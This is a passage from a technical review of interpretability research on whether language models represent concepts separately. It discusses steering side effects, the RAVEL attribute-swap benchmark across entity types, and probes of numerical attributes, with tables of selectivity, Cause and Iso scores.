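| Shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.50 (1.67) |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.72 (1.21) |

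The Top-K autoencoder keeps only the most active units for each input. The shift autoencoder trains on the differences between pairs of sentences.

Mean selectivity ranges from 0.25 to 0.84. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the target effect. If they are spread over seven to nine values, the average side effect is about half the size of the target effect at a selectivity of 0.25, and about a seventh at 0.84. The features affect their own concept more than they affect others on average, but changing one concept still changes others.

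Stronger correlation between the two concepts in the autoencoders' training data did not reliably reduce selectivity. When the correlation increased from 0.1 to 0.9, mean selectivity rose in four of the six comparisons and fell in two. Mueller and colleagues give no error bars for these scores, so small differences may be noise. At a correlation of 1, however, their sample texts show the two concepts changing together. For example, steering Pythia towards positive sentiment with an autoencoder trained at that correlation produced a sentence about a high-fidelity material in an air-conditioning system.

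One objection is that Mueller and colleagues steered the wrong units, since the units that detect a concept in the input may not be those that control it in the output. They checked this by choosing units according to their estimated effect on the final-layer probe. Steering these units had much larger effects, but selectivity and independence were generally slightly lower.

Two other features of the design could have lowered the scores. Steering only one of the ten or so units that encode a concept may have a weak effect on the target, which reduces selectivity even if the side effects are modest. Steering at five times the highest normal activation is also likely to take the representation well outside its usual range. Mueller and colleagues report the scores only for autoencoder units, not for steering along the probes' directions, which had the cleanest read-out.

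### Why effects that add up can still be unselective

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. They call the features disjoint if, for a given concept,

Δ(i and j together) = Δ(i alone) + Δ(j alone),

where Δ is the change in the concept's log-odds. They tried five steering strengths and compared the predicted sum with the actual change. The fit was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00.

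This is compatible with the low selectivity because additivity and selectivity are separate properties. Suppose the tense feature raises tense by 2 and sentiment by 1, while the sentiment feature raises sentiment by 3 and tense by 0.5. If steering both raises tense by 2.5 and sentiment by 4, the effects add up exactly, even though each feature changes both concepts.

In a linear system this always happens. If w is the direction along which a probe reads tense, and u and v are the two steering vectors, then

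w · (h + u + v) = w · h + w · u + w · v.

The term w · v is the side effect of the sentiment feature on tense, and the sum holds whether that term is zero or large. Real networks are not linear, so the close fit does show that the features barely amplify or cancel each other's effects. Mueller and colleagues also say that the features operate in separate subspaces, but the test can't establish this, because the effects of two overlapping vectors add up just as well.

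However, if effects are additive and also scale in proportion to steering strength, including negative strengths, a researcher can cancel a side effect. In the example above, steering tense at full strength and sentiment at minus one third strength raises tense by about 1.83 and leaves sentiment unchanged. A combination of units may therefore be selective even if each unit alone has low selectivity.

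Mueller and colleagues report these fits only for positive sentiment and the science domain, so the effects on tense and voice may not add up as well.

### Grammar against meaning

Voice and tense are grammatical, while sentiment and domain concern meaning, so the experiment tests two kinds of concept in the same sentences, models and autoencoders, which is rare. For each autoencoder, Mueller and colleagues use heatmaps to show how steering each concept value affects every other one. They describe strong effects on the targets and significant effects on unrelated concepts throughout, but they don't compare the grammatical pair with the semantic pair or report separate scores for each. The high maximum scores in the table show that some concepts do better than others, but not which ones.

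They did repeat one experiment with past tense and passive voice as the correlated pair. The results were broadly the same as for sentiment and domain, with probes outperforming the autoencoders until the correlation reached about 0.9. But this experiment tested read-out, and they don't report steering scores for it, so it doesn't show whether grammatical concepts have fewer side effects than semantic ones. A fair comparison would have to correct for the different numbers of off-target values and measure both pairs at equal effects on the target.

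### Side effects among many behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects among 67 behaviours of chat models, such as conciseness, thoroughness and admitting uncertainty, in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered each behaviour at five strengths and had another language model rate every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Steering in random directions moved the ratings by only about 0.007 points.

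Steering towards concept A often affected concept B differently from how steering towards B affected A. In the smallest model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine between two concepts' directions is the same in either order, so it can't predict this asymmetry. Cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best similarity measure tested explained 23%. These results are a strong reason not to infer side effects from the angle between two concepts' directions.

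The size of a side effect depended mostly on which behaviour was affected, and less on which was steered. If the same is true of categories, attributes and relations, one of these families could score badly because its concepts are easily disturbed, even if steering them disturbs little else. Researchers would need to report both how easily each family's concepts are disturbed and how much steering them disturbs other concepts.

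Ong and colleagues also found that a single pattern, running roughly from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the side effects. Many of the apparent links between behaviours may therefore come from this shared change in style, although about half of the significant links remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed the pattern.

Steering strength also complicates these measurements. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined eleven measures of side effects and found that side effects generally grew as steering made the model express the target concept more strongly. At low strengths, some unrelated abilities improved slightly. A family that needs stronger steering could therefore show more side effects without being more entangled at any given strength.

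### Whether abstract concepts are easier to steer

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, compared groups of concepts within one experiment, but they measured steering success rather than side effects. They sorted 150 concepts into three levels of abstraction. The low level covers the form of a response, such as emojis, capital letters or exactly three bullet points. The middle level covers manner, such as a formal tone or a warning. The high level covers personas, topics and overall framing, such as writing as a lawyer or mentioning physics.

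They steered three small models on 50 prompts, using either the difference between average representations or the weights of a probe. A response counted as a success if it expressed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. With the difference method, the success rates were:

| Model | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10% | 24% | 23% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 12% | 30% | 27% |
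| LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct | 9% | 21% | 20% |

The probe method gave the same order. Interventions on low-level concepts succeeded about half as often as those on middle-level ones, while success rates for middle- and high-level concepts never differed by more than about three percentage points.

Fan and colleagues conclude that steering vectors capture surface properties less well than abstract ones. That may be right, but many of the surface properties they tested are hard to produce for other reasons. Writing exactly four sentences requires counting, and an exact opening phrase allows no variation, whereas a response can mention physics in countless ways. The success rates also average over every steering strength they tried, including those that were far too weak or too strong, so a low rate may mean that steering toward a concept works only within a narrow range of strengths.

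The levels don't correspond to categories, attributes and relations either. Passive voice is a middle-level concept here, responding in Chinese is low-level, and mentioning mathematics is high-level. All 150 concepts describe the model's response rather than facts about entities, such as which continent Paris is in.

Successful steering isn't necessarily selective. If steering towards a formal tone also makes every answer longer and more cautious, Fan and colleagues still count it as a success as long as the answer is coherent. Conversely, a vector meant to produce three bullet points may rarely succeed but leave everything else unchanged. Shi and colleagues note that comparisons of steering methods often don't test off-target concepts, and describe a study of clinical concepts that scores target and off-target probes together. The study sorts concepts into those that can be steered selectively,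 those that the model encodes but entangles with others, and those that show no sign of being encoded. A low success rate alone isn't enough to distinguish the second group from the third.

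## Attributes of entities: which can be changed separately

RAVEL, the benchmark behind the Cause and Iso scores, provides the most direct comparison of attributes for facts about entities. Huang and colleagues tested 23 attributes in one model, Llama2-7B, using the same methods for each. The methods could separate some pairs of attributes but not others, and cities scored much better than verbs. The differences between pairs of city attributes are fairly reliable, but the ranking of entity types is not, because the tests were not equally hard for every type and a later experiment on another model produced a very different order.

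### Twenty-three attributes and two tests

The five entity types cover different kinds of knowledge. Cities and Nobel laureates have factual attributes, such as a city's time zone or the year of a prize. Verbs have linguistic attributes, such as the past tense. The attributes of physical objects and occupations are mostly matters of common sense, such as whether a towel is soft or where a software developer works.

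Huang and colleagues kept only the entities and prompts on which Llama2-7B was most accurate, to limit the effect of missing knowledge. This left 800 cities, 600 laureates, 600 verbs, 400 objects and 400 occupations. The model's average accuracy on each type was between 94% and 97%, so gaps in its knowledge can't explain much of the difference between types.

Huang and colleagues score each feature on two tests:

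- **Unseen entities.** They learn the feature from half of the entities and test it on others, using the same prompts.
- **Unseen contexts.** They test the feature on the same entities in new prompts.

The first test is usually harder, because a feature that works only for a fixed list of cities will fail on new ones.

### Which city attributes come apart

The six city attributes were chosen to depend on each other to different degrees. A city's country determines its continent, but not the reverse. Its time zone is good evidence of its country but doesn't determine it. Latitude and longitude are less closely correlated than either of these pairs, but both are numbers.

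DAS, which trains only on changing the target attribute, found features with large side effects. Swapping any of these features also tended to change continent and time zone. For instance, swapping the continent feature changed the time zone to the other city's value 62% of the time. This is partly because most time zones in the data start with the name of a continent, as in "Europe/Moscow".

MDAS, which is also trained to leave other attributes unchanged, greatly reduced these side effects. It could separate language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude.

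The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods: DAS, MDAS, an adversarial probe and two versions of binary masking. The probe searches for a subspace whose removal stops a linear classifier from predicting the attribute, and binary masking learns which neurons to swap. Because the methods work so differently, their agreement suggests that the difficulty comes from the model and not from any one method. But all five were applied only to the last token of the name, so separate copies of the attributes could still exist elsewhere.

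The average scores make these pairs look better separated than they are. On unseen cities, the MDAS feature for country had an Iso of 82.7%. Iso averages over the five other attributes, so it would still be 80% if swapping country always changed language and left the other four unchanged. Latitude had an Iso of 91.4%, so its side effects on the five other attributes add up to 43 percentage points. If they all fell on longitude, the latitude feature would change longitude in 43% of cases, almost as often as it changed latitude itself (47.6%).

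Correlation is an obvious explanation for why country and language are hard to change separately, but a weaker one for latitude and longitude. Those two may be hard to separate because the model uses a shared code for numbers, which could affect other numerical attributes too.

Separation also depends on the layer. In layer 8, MDAS could change a city's country fairly often, but Iso was only about 50%. By layer 16, Iso had risen to about 80% and the overall score had peaked. This may be because the layer 8 representation still mainly encodes which city it is, and the model has not yet computed the country as a separate fact. Changing the country there would therefore change the city's other attributes too. If so, entanglement in early layers reflects an unfinished lookup of facts rather than two fully formed concepts sharing the same space.

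Attributes don't become separable at the same depth in every model. Chaudhary and Geiger found that country and continent were separable even in the earliest layers of GPT-2 small, though their test involved only those two attributes.

### Comparing the five entity types

On unseen entities, the average MDAS scores were 73.4 for cities, 60.9 for physical objects, 60.8 for Nobel laureates, 56.0 for occupations and 49.5 for verbs. The verb score indicates no separation. On unseen contexts, objects rose to 73.4, above cities at 70.6. Laureates reached 69.2, occupations 60.9 and verbs only 53.8.

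Changing one attribute of a verb had fewer side effects than changing one attribute of a city. Average Iso on unseen entities ranged from about 83% to 90.2% across the five types, and verbs had the highest. The MDAS features for verbs had few side effects because they had few effects of any kind. Nearly all of the difference between cities and verbs is in Cause, which averaged 57.1% for cities and 8.8% for verbs.

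This results from how MDAS trains. If no subspace can change the past tense of a verb without also changing its other attributes, a feature that changes nothing at least incurs no penalty for side effects. A low score then means MDAS failed to find a separate feature, for whatever reason.

The table gives the MDAS scores for all 23 attributes in Llama2-7B, as percentages. It also gives the number of values each attribute takes and the accuracy of a linear probe on entities it was not trained on.

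| Attribute | Values | Probe accuracy | Cause, unseen entities | Iso, unseen entities | Cause, unseen contexts | Iso, unseen contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City: continent | 6 | 0.96 | 69.2 | 92.1 | 64.9 | 86.6 |
| City: country | 158 | 0.78 | 65.6 | 82.7 | 70.7 | 70.5 |
| City: time zone | 267 | 0.68 | 62.4 | 92.9 | 57.5 | 90.0 |
| City: language | 159 | 0.60 | 51.7 | 86.4 | 20.0 | 90.3 |
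| City: latitude | 122 | 0.18 | 47.6 | 91.4 | 57.0 | 88.0 |
| City: longitude | 317 | 0.13 | 46.0 | 93.1 | 62.0 | 89.8 |
| Laureate: gender | 4 | 0.93 | 78.0 | 93.4 | 73.0 | 93.4 |
| Laureate: field | 7 | 0.82 | 58.0 | 86.9 | 72.0 | 90.2 |
| Laureate: country of birth | 81 | 0.63 | 28.0 | 88.8 | 72.8 | 86.6 |
| Laureate: award year | 118 | 0.08 | 4.0 | 83.6 | 27.4 | 80.2 |
| Laureate: birth year | 145 | 0.01 | 2.0 | 85.2 | 12.3 | 83.9 |
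| Object: biological category | 29 | 0.90 | 49.8 | 85.1 | 73.0 | 84.8 |
| Object: size | 4 | 0.86 | 19.5 | 88.5 | 46.0 | 87.8 |
| Object: texture | 2 | 0.75 | 46.5 | 91.5 | 65.0 | 86.3 |
| Object: color | 12 | 0.49 | 19.8 | 87.0 | 61.5 | 83.1 |
| Occupation: work location | 128 | 0.44 | 14.5 | 83.7 | 27.0 | 74.1 |
| Occupation: industry | 280 | 0.43 | 17.5 | 82.5 | 38.7 | 70.1 |
| Occupation: gender bias | 9 | 0.17 | 70.0 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 81.0 |
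| Occupation: duty | 650 | 0.06 | 12.0 | 82.5 | 32.0 | 78.7 |
| Verb: definition | 986 | 0.03 | 6.5 | 97.6 | 21.5 | 94.5 |
| Verb: past tense | 986 | 0.00 | 1.2 | 88.4 | 17.3 | 74.2 |
| Verb: pronunciation | 986 | 0.00 | 25.0 | 89.5 | 44.0 | 84.3 |
| Verb: third-person singular | 986 | 0.00 | 2.5 | 85.4 | 24.3 | 70.3 |

The number of values counts different wordings separately, which is why gender has four (male, female, his and her).

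Scores can differ more between attributes of the same type of entity than between types. On unseen entities, a laureate's gender has an overall score of 85.7 and a laureate's birth year 43.6. This 42-point gap is much larger than the 24-point gap between the averages for cities and verbs. For occupations, gender bias scores 77.5, while the other three attributes average 48.8, slightly below the average for verbs. The average for a type therefore depends heavily on which attributes the researchers included.

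The table also compares a category with attributes within one experiment. On unseen objects, biological category scores 67.5, close to texture (69.0) and well above size (54.0) and color (53.4). On unseen contexts, category scores highest at 78.9, followed by texture (75.7), color (72.3) and size (66.9). However, this is only one category, and it beats texture by a small margin in only one of the two tests.

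Small differences between these scores may not mean much, because each score comes from a single run. The Cause score for language is 51.7% on unseen cities but 20.0% on unseen contexts, even though unseen contexts should have been the easier test.

### Why verb forms are the hard case

In RAVEL, a verb's past-tense attribute is its past form, such as "walked" for "walk". A test might start with the prompt "present tense: walk, past tense:" and swap in the past-tense feature of "sing". The model should then answer "sang". If the prompt asks for the third-person singular instead, the same swap should leave the answer as "walks".

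Neither DAS nor MDAS came close to this:

| Method | Test | Cause | Iso | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Unseen verbs | 92.0 | 11.9 | 52.0 |
| MDAS | Unseen verbs | 1.2 | 88.4 | 44.8 |
| DAS | Unseen contexts | 93.3 | 8.7 | 51.0 |
| MDAS | Unseen contexts | 17.3 | 74.2 | 45.8 |

The DAS feature turned "walked" into "sang" but usually changed the verb's other attributes too. The MDAS feature usually changed nothing. MDAS did badly even on verbs from its training set, so its failure isn't only a failure to generalise to new verbs.

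These results could mean that the model has entangled two grammatical concepts. A simpler explanation is that the model may encode only which verb it is at the verb's token, and work out the required form later, when the prompt requires it. The model would then have no separate past-tense feature to swap. Getting "sang" would require replacing "walk" with "sing", which would change every other form as well.

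The success of DAS on new verbs fits this explanation, because a subspace that encodes a verb's identity should work for any verb, including ones absent from training. The probe's accuracy of 0.00 also fits, but it was nearly inevitable because each verb has its own past form, so the correct answer for a new verb is generally not among the answers the probe learned to choose from.

The forms of a verb are also an extreme case of correlation. With 986 past forms for 986 verbs, the past form identifies the verb and so determines its other forms. Any feature that encodes the past form must therefore also carry information about the singular. Knowing a city's continent, by contrast, still leaves many possible languages. If the model stored each verb form separately, an intervention could still change one without the other, but a probe could not show that they were separate.

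Pronunciation is a partial exception. On unseen contexts, the MDAS feature for it had a Cause of 44.0% and an Iso of 84.3%, for an overall score of 64.2. DAS scored about the same, at 63.2. This would make sense if the model stores each word's pronunciation separately but derives most past forms by rule.

The model may store "sang" with the verb "sing" because no general rule produces it, whereas it could build "walked" when needed. If irregular past forms were easier to swap separately than regular ones, this would support the explanation that the regular forms don't exist at the verb's token. Huang and colleagues give a single score for all verbs.

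These results provide little evidence about the tense of a sentence, which a model could represent cleanly without having a separate feature for each verb's past form.

### How fair the comparison between types is

Pairs of entities that share a value would inflate the scores of attributes with few values. Huang and colleagues don't describe removing such pairs, but their scores suggest they did. For object size, binary masking scored 2.0% on Cause and 98.0% on Iso, so the swap had almost no effect. Size has four values, so at least a quarter of randomly chosen pairs must share one, and including those pairs would have raised Cause to at least about 25%.

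An attribute with few possible values is still easier to change to the intended value by chance. Texture is either soft or hard, so any swap that disturbs the model enough to flip its answer produces the intended value. A birth year that changes at random will almost never match the other laureate's. Binary masking had a Cause of 30.0% for texture, although it left 97.7% of the other answers unchanged.

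Shared values may also raise Iso. Principal component analysis, an unsupervised method that did best when it swapped many dimensions at once, had an average Iso of 4.0% for verbs and 33.7% for objects. Two verbs almost never share a form, but two objects often share a texture, so the model's answer about texture can stay the same even when a swap makes it treat one object as another. Less complete swaps for objects may explain some of the difference, since Cause was also lower for objects (52.9%, compared with 78.6% for verbs).

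A bigger problem is that the scores for cities come from layer 16 and those for the other four types from layer 7. The country of a city was still far from isolated in layer 8, so cities might have scored much worse in layer 7. Verbs might also have scored better in layer 16. The differences in the ranking could therefore come from the layers rather than the types.

Some scores may also be low because the model does not yet encode the attribute in a way that carries over to new entities by layer 7, where Huang and colleagues trained probes for every entity type. The probes' accuracy on unseen entities ranged from 0.96 for continent to 0.00 for three of the verb attributes. Across the 23 attributes in the table, this accuracy has a correlation of about 0.66 with Cause on unseen entities. If the model does not yet encode a laureate's birth year in a way that carries over to new people, no swap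 can change it reliably, and the low Cause score is not due to interference from other attributes.

There are exceptions. The probe was right about the size of 86% of new objects, but MDAS changed the size in only 19.5% of cases, so a low Cause score doesn't always mean that the information is missing. A swap can also succeed when the probe is weak. For the gender bias of occupations, the probe was right only 17% of the time, but MDAS succeeded in 70.0% of cases.

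On unseen contexts, the probes were right at least 99% of the time for every attribute, including those that scored 0.00 on unseen entities. However, the probes could have memorised each entity's label in this test.

### Llama3-8B gives a different order

*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on Llama3-8B using MDAS at the last token of the name, as before, and a new method, also called HyperDAS. The new method trains a second network that takes a description such as "the country of a city" and selects both the tokens and the subspace to swap.

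For every type of entity, Sun and colleagues reported results from the best layer between 10 and 15, which removes most of the difference in layers. They tested on new prompts but mostly on the same entities, so their results are most comparable to the earlier scores for unseen contexts. The table gives the average of Cause and Iso. The symmetric version of HyperDAS has to treat the two prompts alike when it chooses tokens, while the asymmetric version can take a value from one token of a name and insert it at a different one.

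| Entity type | MDAS, Llama2-7B | MDAS, Llama3-8B | HyperDAS, asymmetric | HyperDAS, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical objects | 73.4 | 91.5 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| Cities | 70.6 | 66.9 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Nobel laureates | 69.2 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 73.8 |
| Occupations | 60.9 | 69.4 | 74.8 | 68.1 |
| Verbs | 53.8 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 62.6 |

With MDAS, verbs rose from last place to second, and cities fell from second place to last. With asymmetric HyperDAS, verbs came first, with a Cause score of 93.0% and an Iso score of 98.9%. If these numbers are right, the model can answer "sang" for the past tense of "walk" and still give "walks" for the singular. If only the verb's identity could be swapped, both answers would change.

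The two experiments differ in the attributes tested as well as in the model and layer. For verbs, Sun and colleagues kept only the past tense and the singular, so changing one had to leave only the other unchanged. They also left out the gender bias of occupations, which had been by far the best-separated occupation attribute. But the past tense and the singular were two of the verb attributes that MDAS separated worst in Llama2-7B, so the selection doesn't explain the improvement in any simple way.

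The HyperDAS score for verbs is probably too high, partly because it depends on being able to use different tokens in the two prompts. In the symmetric version, the Cause score for verbs fell to 42.3% and their overall score fell to 62.6, the lowest of any type, while the scores for cities and objects rose slightly.

The other is a possible shortcut. Sun and colleagues noticed that their network could do well by checking which attribute the prompt asked about and skipping the swap whenever it wasn't the target. They prevented this by hiding everything in the prompt from the mention of the attribute onwards. However, some of RAVEL's prompts show pairs such as "write: wrote; look: looked" before the verb. The model's representation of the verb can therefore encode that a past form comes next, and HyperDAS may be able to detect this without seeing the rest of the prompt.

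MDAS can't select tokens or skip swaps, yet it scored 77.0 for verbs in Llama3-8B. Verb forms therefore seem at least partly separable in that model's middle layers. The results don't show whether Llama2-7B differs from Llama3-8B or whether Huang and colleagues looked too early in the network.

One result from the first experiment did reappear. HyperDAS chose very similar subspaces for the latitude and longitude of cities. The subspaces it chose for different attributes of the same entity type were all fairly similar, but these two were especially so.

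### Continent, country and language in other models

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) used RAVEL to compare seven designs of sparse autoencoder and found that Matryoshka did best, but it did not rank the attributes. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) allows a comparison of three attributes of cities, which it tested in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

In their test, half of the prompts ask about the attribute whose feature the researchers swap, and half ask about a different attribute. The score is the percentage of answers that match the expected answer, so it is much like the average of Cause and Iso. They train DAS on both kinds of prompt, which makes their version closer to MDAS.

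*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) later reported results from an open competition on the same data. One team added a non-linear step to DAS and tested two variants on Llama-3.1-8B. The two variants scored almost the same. The table shows the scores in the best layer, with the simpler variant in the last row.

| Model and method | Continent | Language | Country |
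|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, whole representation | 62 | 56 | 57 |
| Gemma-2-2B, DAS | 85 | 70 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, whole representation | 62 | 57 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DAS | 83 | 70 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, non-linear DAS | 89 | 79 | 79 |

With ordinary DAS, continent separated best in both models, followed by language and then country. Averaged over layers, the order was the same for all four methods that select a feature, including one based on sparse autoencoders. Continent also scored highest of the three in a third model, Llama2-7B.

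Continent has a higher baseline, with a score of 62 from swapping the whole representation, but this doesn't account for most of its lead. On a scale where the baseline is 0 and a perfect score is 1, DAS in Llama-3.1-8B scores 0.55 for continent, 0.30 for language and 0.23 for country. In Gemma-2-2B, the scores are 0.61, 0.32 and 0.23.

The way the facts depend on each other might explain this order. If the model derives a city's continent and language from its country, changing the country will tend to change the other two, while changing the continent will not change the country. Country would then score worst because the other attributes follow from it. This is only a guess about how the models work, but it doesn't require assuming that some kinds of attribute are inherently more entangled than others.

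With non-linear DAS, the corrected scores become 0.71 for continent, 0.51 for language and 0.55 for country, so country no longer scores below language. Perhaps the linear methods had missed some of the separation. But Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods are flexible enough to find features that the model doesn't have, and they ask for further checks before anyone attributes the new features to the model.

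## Numerical attributes: whether different quantities share one code

A shared code for numbers could explain why latitude and longitude were so hard to separate in RAVEL. Numbers are ordered, so a model could encode "large" or "late" once and reuse it for many attributes. Numerical attributes also share an output vocabulary. "1850" can be a year, an elevation in metres or the population of a village, whereas "Asia" can be a continent but not a language.

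Experiments suggest that different quantities partly share a code. Editing a model's representation of one quantity often shifts others, even unrelated ones, and a probe trained on one quantity can sometimes predict another. But there is no direct evidence of a single code for all numbers, and part of the overlap may come from how famous the entities are.

### Directions that raise or lower a number

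Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked four models for six attributes of well-known entities: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. They used 1,000 entities per attribute and recorded the number the model gave and its representation at the last token of the entity's name, about 30% of the way through the network.

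They then applied partial least squares (PLS), which looks for the direction w of length 1 that maximises

Cov(Xw, y),

where X holds the representations and y the model's answers. It then removes what this direction explains, finds the next one, and combines the first k into a prediction. Principal component analysis, by contrast, favours directions along which representations vary most, even if that variation has nothing to do with birth years.

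In Llama 2 13B, seven PLS directions predicted birth year with an R² of 0.91, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average. The best R² was 0.84 for death year, 0.82 for latitude, 0.79 for both longitude and population, and only 0.43 for elevation. Across the models, two to six directions were generally enough to get within 5% of the best R².

Heinzerling and Inui tested whether the model uses these directions by adding multiples of one direction at a time to the representations of new entities. Llama 2 13B correctly gives 1902 as Karl Popper's birth year. Moving along one birth-year direction changed its answer to years ranging from 1880 to 2012. The answers changed in jumps, and some were absurd. For example, moving along a population direction raised the model's answer for the population of Zittau, a German town, from 40,000 to 7.5 billion,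 roughly the population of the Earth.

They scored each edit by the rank correlation between its strength and the number the model gave. A score of 1 means that stronger edits always gave larger numbers. They then repeated the edits while asking about other attributes, using nine attributes in all:

| Model | Effect on the edited attribute | Effect on other attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.53 |
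| Llama 2 13B | 0.85 | 0.58 |

In the smaller model, editing one quantity changed other quantities almost as consistently as the targeted one. Heinzerling and Inui hypothesize that this model has a shared subspace for generic numerical ranges, while the larger model also has subspaces for particular attributes. They say this hypothesis needs more work.

They also point out that some side effects are reasonable. Editing birth years moved death years with a score of 0.68, but someone born a century later should also die later. But this can't explain most of the side effects, because the tests also applied directions fitted on people to questions about places. In Llama 2 7B, the side effects averaged 0.53 with a spread of only 0.11, so nearly all of them must have been clearly positive, including those between unrelated attributes such as birth year and population.

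The scores don't measure the size of a side effect. An edit that moves a birth year by a century and a death year by one year could score 1 on both. The 13B model's side effects might therefore be much smaller than its intended effects, or nearly as large.

The directions found for elevation predicted it poorly, yet edits along them changed the stated elevation very consistently, with a score of 0.88. This would make sense if edits along them mostly make numbers larger in general, but Heinzerling and Inui don't test that explanation.

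### Testing a probe for one quantity on another

In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) examined whether models exaggerate the correlations between quantities. They first measured the natural correlations in Wikidata, a public database of facts. A person's birth year and the year they started work have a rank correlation of 0.98. For places, the correlation is 0.57 between area and population, −0.29 between population and latitude, and 0.05 between latitude and longitude.

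They then ran the following test on four models, using 402 people and 777 places for which they had every attribute:

1. Fit a PLS probe on answers to one question, such as "What is the area of Texas?", using 1,000 separate examples.
2. Apply this area probe to the model's representation of a different question, such as "What is the population of Texas?".
3. Compare the probe's predictions with the true populations.

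Area and population correlate at 0.57 in the world, so a probe's area predictions should correlate somewhat with population even if the model represents the two separately. If the predictions correlate at 0.8 with true area, and the probe's errors are unrelated to population, the predictions should correlate with population at roughly 0.8 × 0.57, or 0.46. A correlation of 0.57 would therefore be higher than expected from this probe, even though it matches the correlation in the world.

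Takagi and colleagues found excess correlations of this kind among area, population and latitude in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-32B. Some matched or exceeded the natural correlation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe fitted on the year people's careers began predicted birth year better than the birth-year probe did. The two years rank people in almost the same order in the data, which makes this result less surprising.

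The table gives the average strength of the correlations. In the "name only" condition, the prompt contained just the name of the person or place.

| Model | Same attribute, question | Other attribute, question | Same attribute, name only | Other attribute, name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
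| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.19 |

The correlations with other attributes varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Most pairs are therefore far less entangled than the two career years, and the averages don't show that models exaggerate every correlation.

### Which quantity dominates

Takagi and colleagues used partial correlation to remove the natural link between two attributes. For the area probe's predictions P, true population Y and true area Z, it is

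r(P, Y | Z) = (r(P, Y) − r(P, Z) r(Y, Z)) / √((1 − r(P, Z)²)(1 − r(Y, Z)²)).

Suppose that P, a probe for area, correlates at 0.7 with area and 0.5 with population. Area and population naturally correlate at 0.57, so the partial correlation between P and population, with area held fixed, is about 0.17. Most of the apparent overlap therefore came from larger places tending to have more people. The correlation that remains is called contamination. Fidelity is how well a probe tracks its own attribute once the other is held fixed.

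In Llama 3.1 8B, the population probe had fidelity above 0.7 and contamination by area below 0.3. The area probe had fidelity below 0.6 and contamination by population above 0.4. Birth year similarly dominated career start. The same asymmetries appeared in the other models. Takagi and colleagues suggest that models encode widely reported facts more strongly, and that less common facts get mixed up with them.

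The result for area and population is more reliable than the one for birth year and career start. Birth year and career start have a natural correlation of 0.98, so small differences in a probe's correlations with them change the partial correlation a lot. If a probe's predictions correlate at 0.85 with birth year and 0.83 with career start, their partial correlation with birth year is 0.33. If the two figures are swapped, it is −0.03. Finding the same pattern in four models is only limited reassurance, because all the tests used the same 402 people.

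These are also read-out results, and a probe can find a direction that the model does not use. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted birth-year probes to Llama-2-7B and then swapped the probed value between people. An ordinary least-squares probe fitted the birth years best, but swapping along its direction had no useful effect. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, fitted them less well but found a direction that partly controlled the model's answer.

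PLS should avoid this failure. Emneby and colleagues trace it to ordinary regression amplifying noise along directions in which representations barely vary. The first PLS direction depends on covariance with the target, as does the ridge regression direction under a very heavy penalty. But this direction also reflects anything else that rises with the target. If large places tend to be famous, an area probe will partly measure fame.

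### Irrelevant numbers in the prompt

Numbers in a prompt can shift a model's answer to an unrelated question. Takagi and colleagues tested this by putting questions and answers about other entities before the real question. For example, one prompt gave the areas of four towns, all between 120 and 135, and then asked for the area of Sapporo. They measured how closely the model's answers followed the average of the example numbers, while holding the correct answer fixed.

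In all four models, the answers followed the examples more closely as the number of examples increased. The smaller models were more susceptible. The examples also influenced the models' internal representations, since with eight examples, the value a probe read at the final question mark rose and fell with the examples' average. In the Llama models, this effect peaked in the middle layers and then declined. The gap between the examples' influence on the representation and their influence on the answer was wider in larger models, so these models seem to represent the irrelevant numbers but use them less.

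This is evidence that numbers from the prompt enter the subspace that encodes a remembered fact, but it doesn't test whether different attributes share that subspace, because the examples always gave the same attribute as the question. Testing that would require a prompt that lists populations and then asks for an area. The examples may also be somewhat relevant to the answer, since four similar areas are a reasonable hint about the expected scale.

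More recent work on anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull an estimate towards it, suggests some shared mechanisms. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) found that the parts of a model that carry a low number's influence mostly carry a high number's too. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), longer reasoning left anchoring unchanged, while telling models to restate every number reduced it slightly, but not significantly in statistical terms.

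### Questions whose answer is not a number

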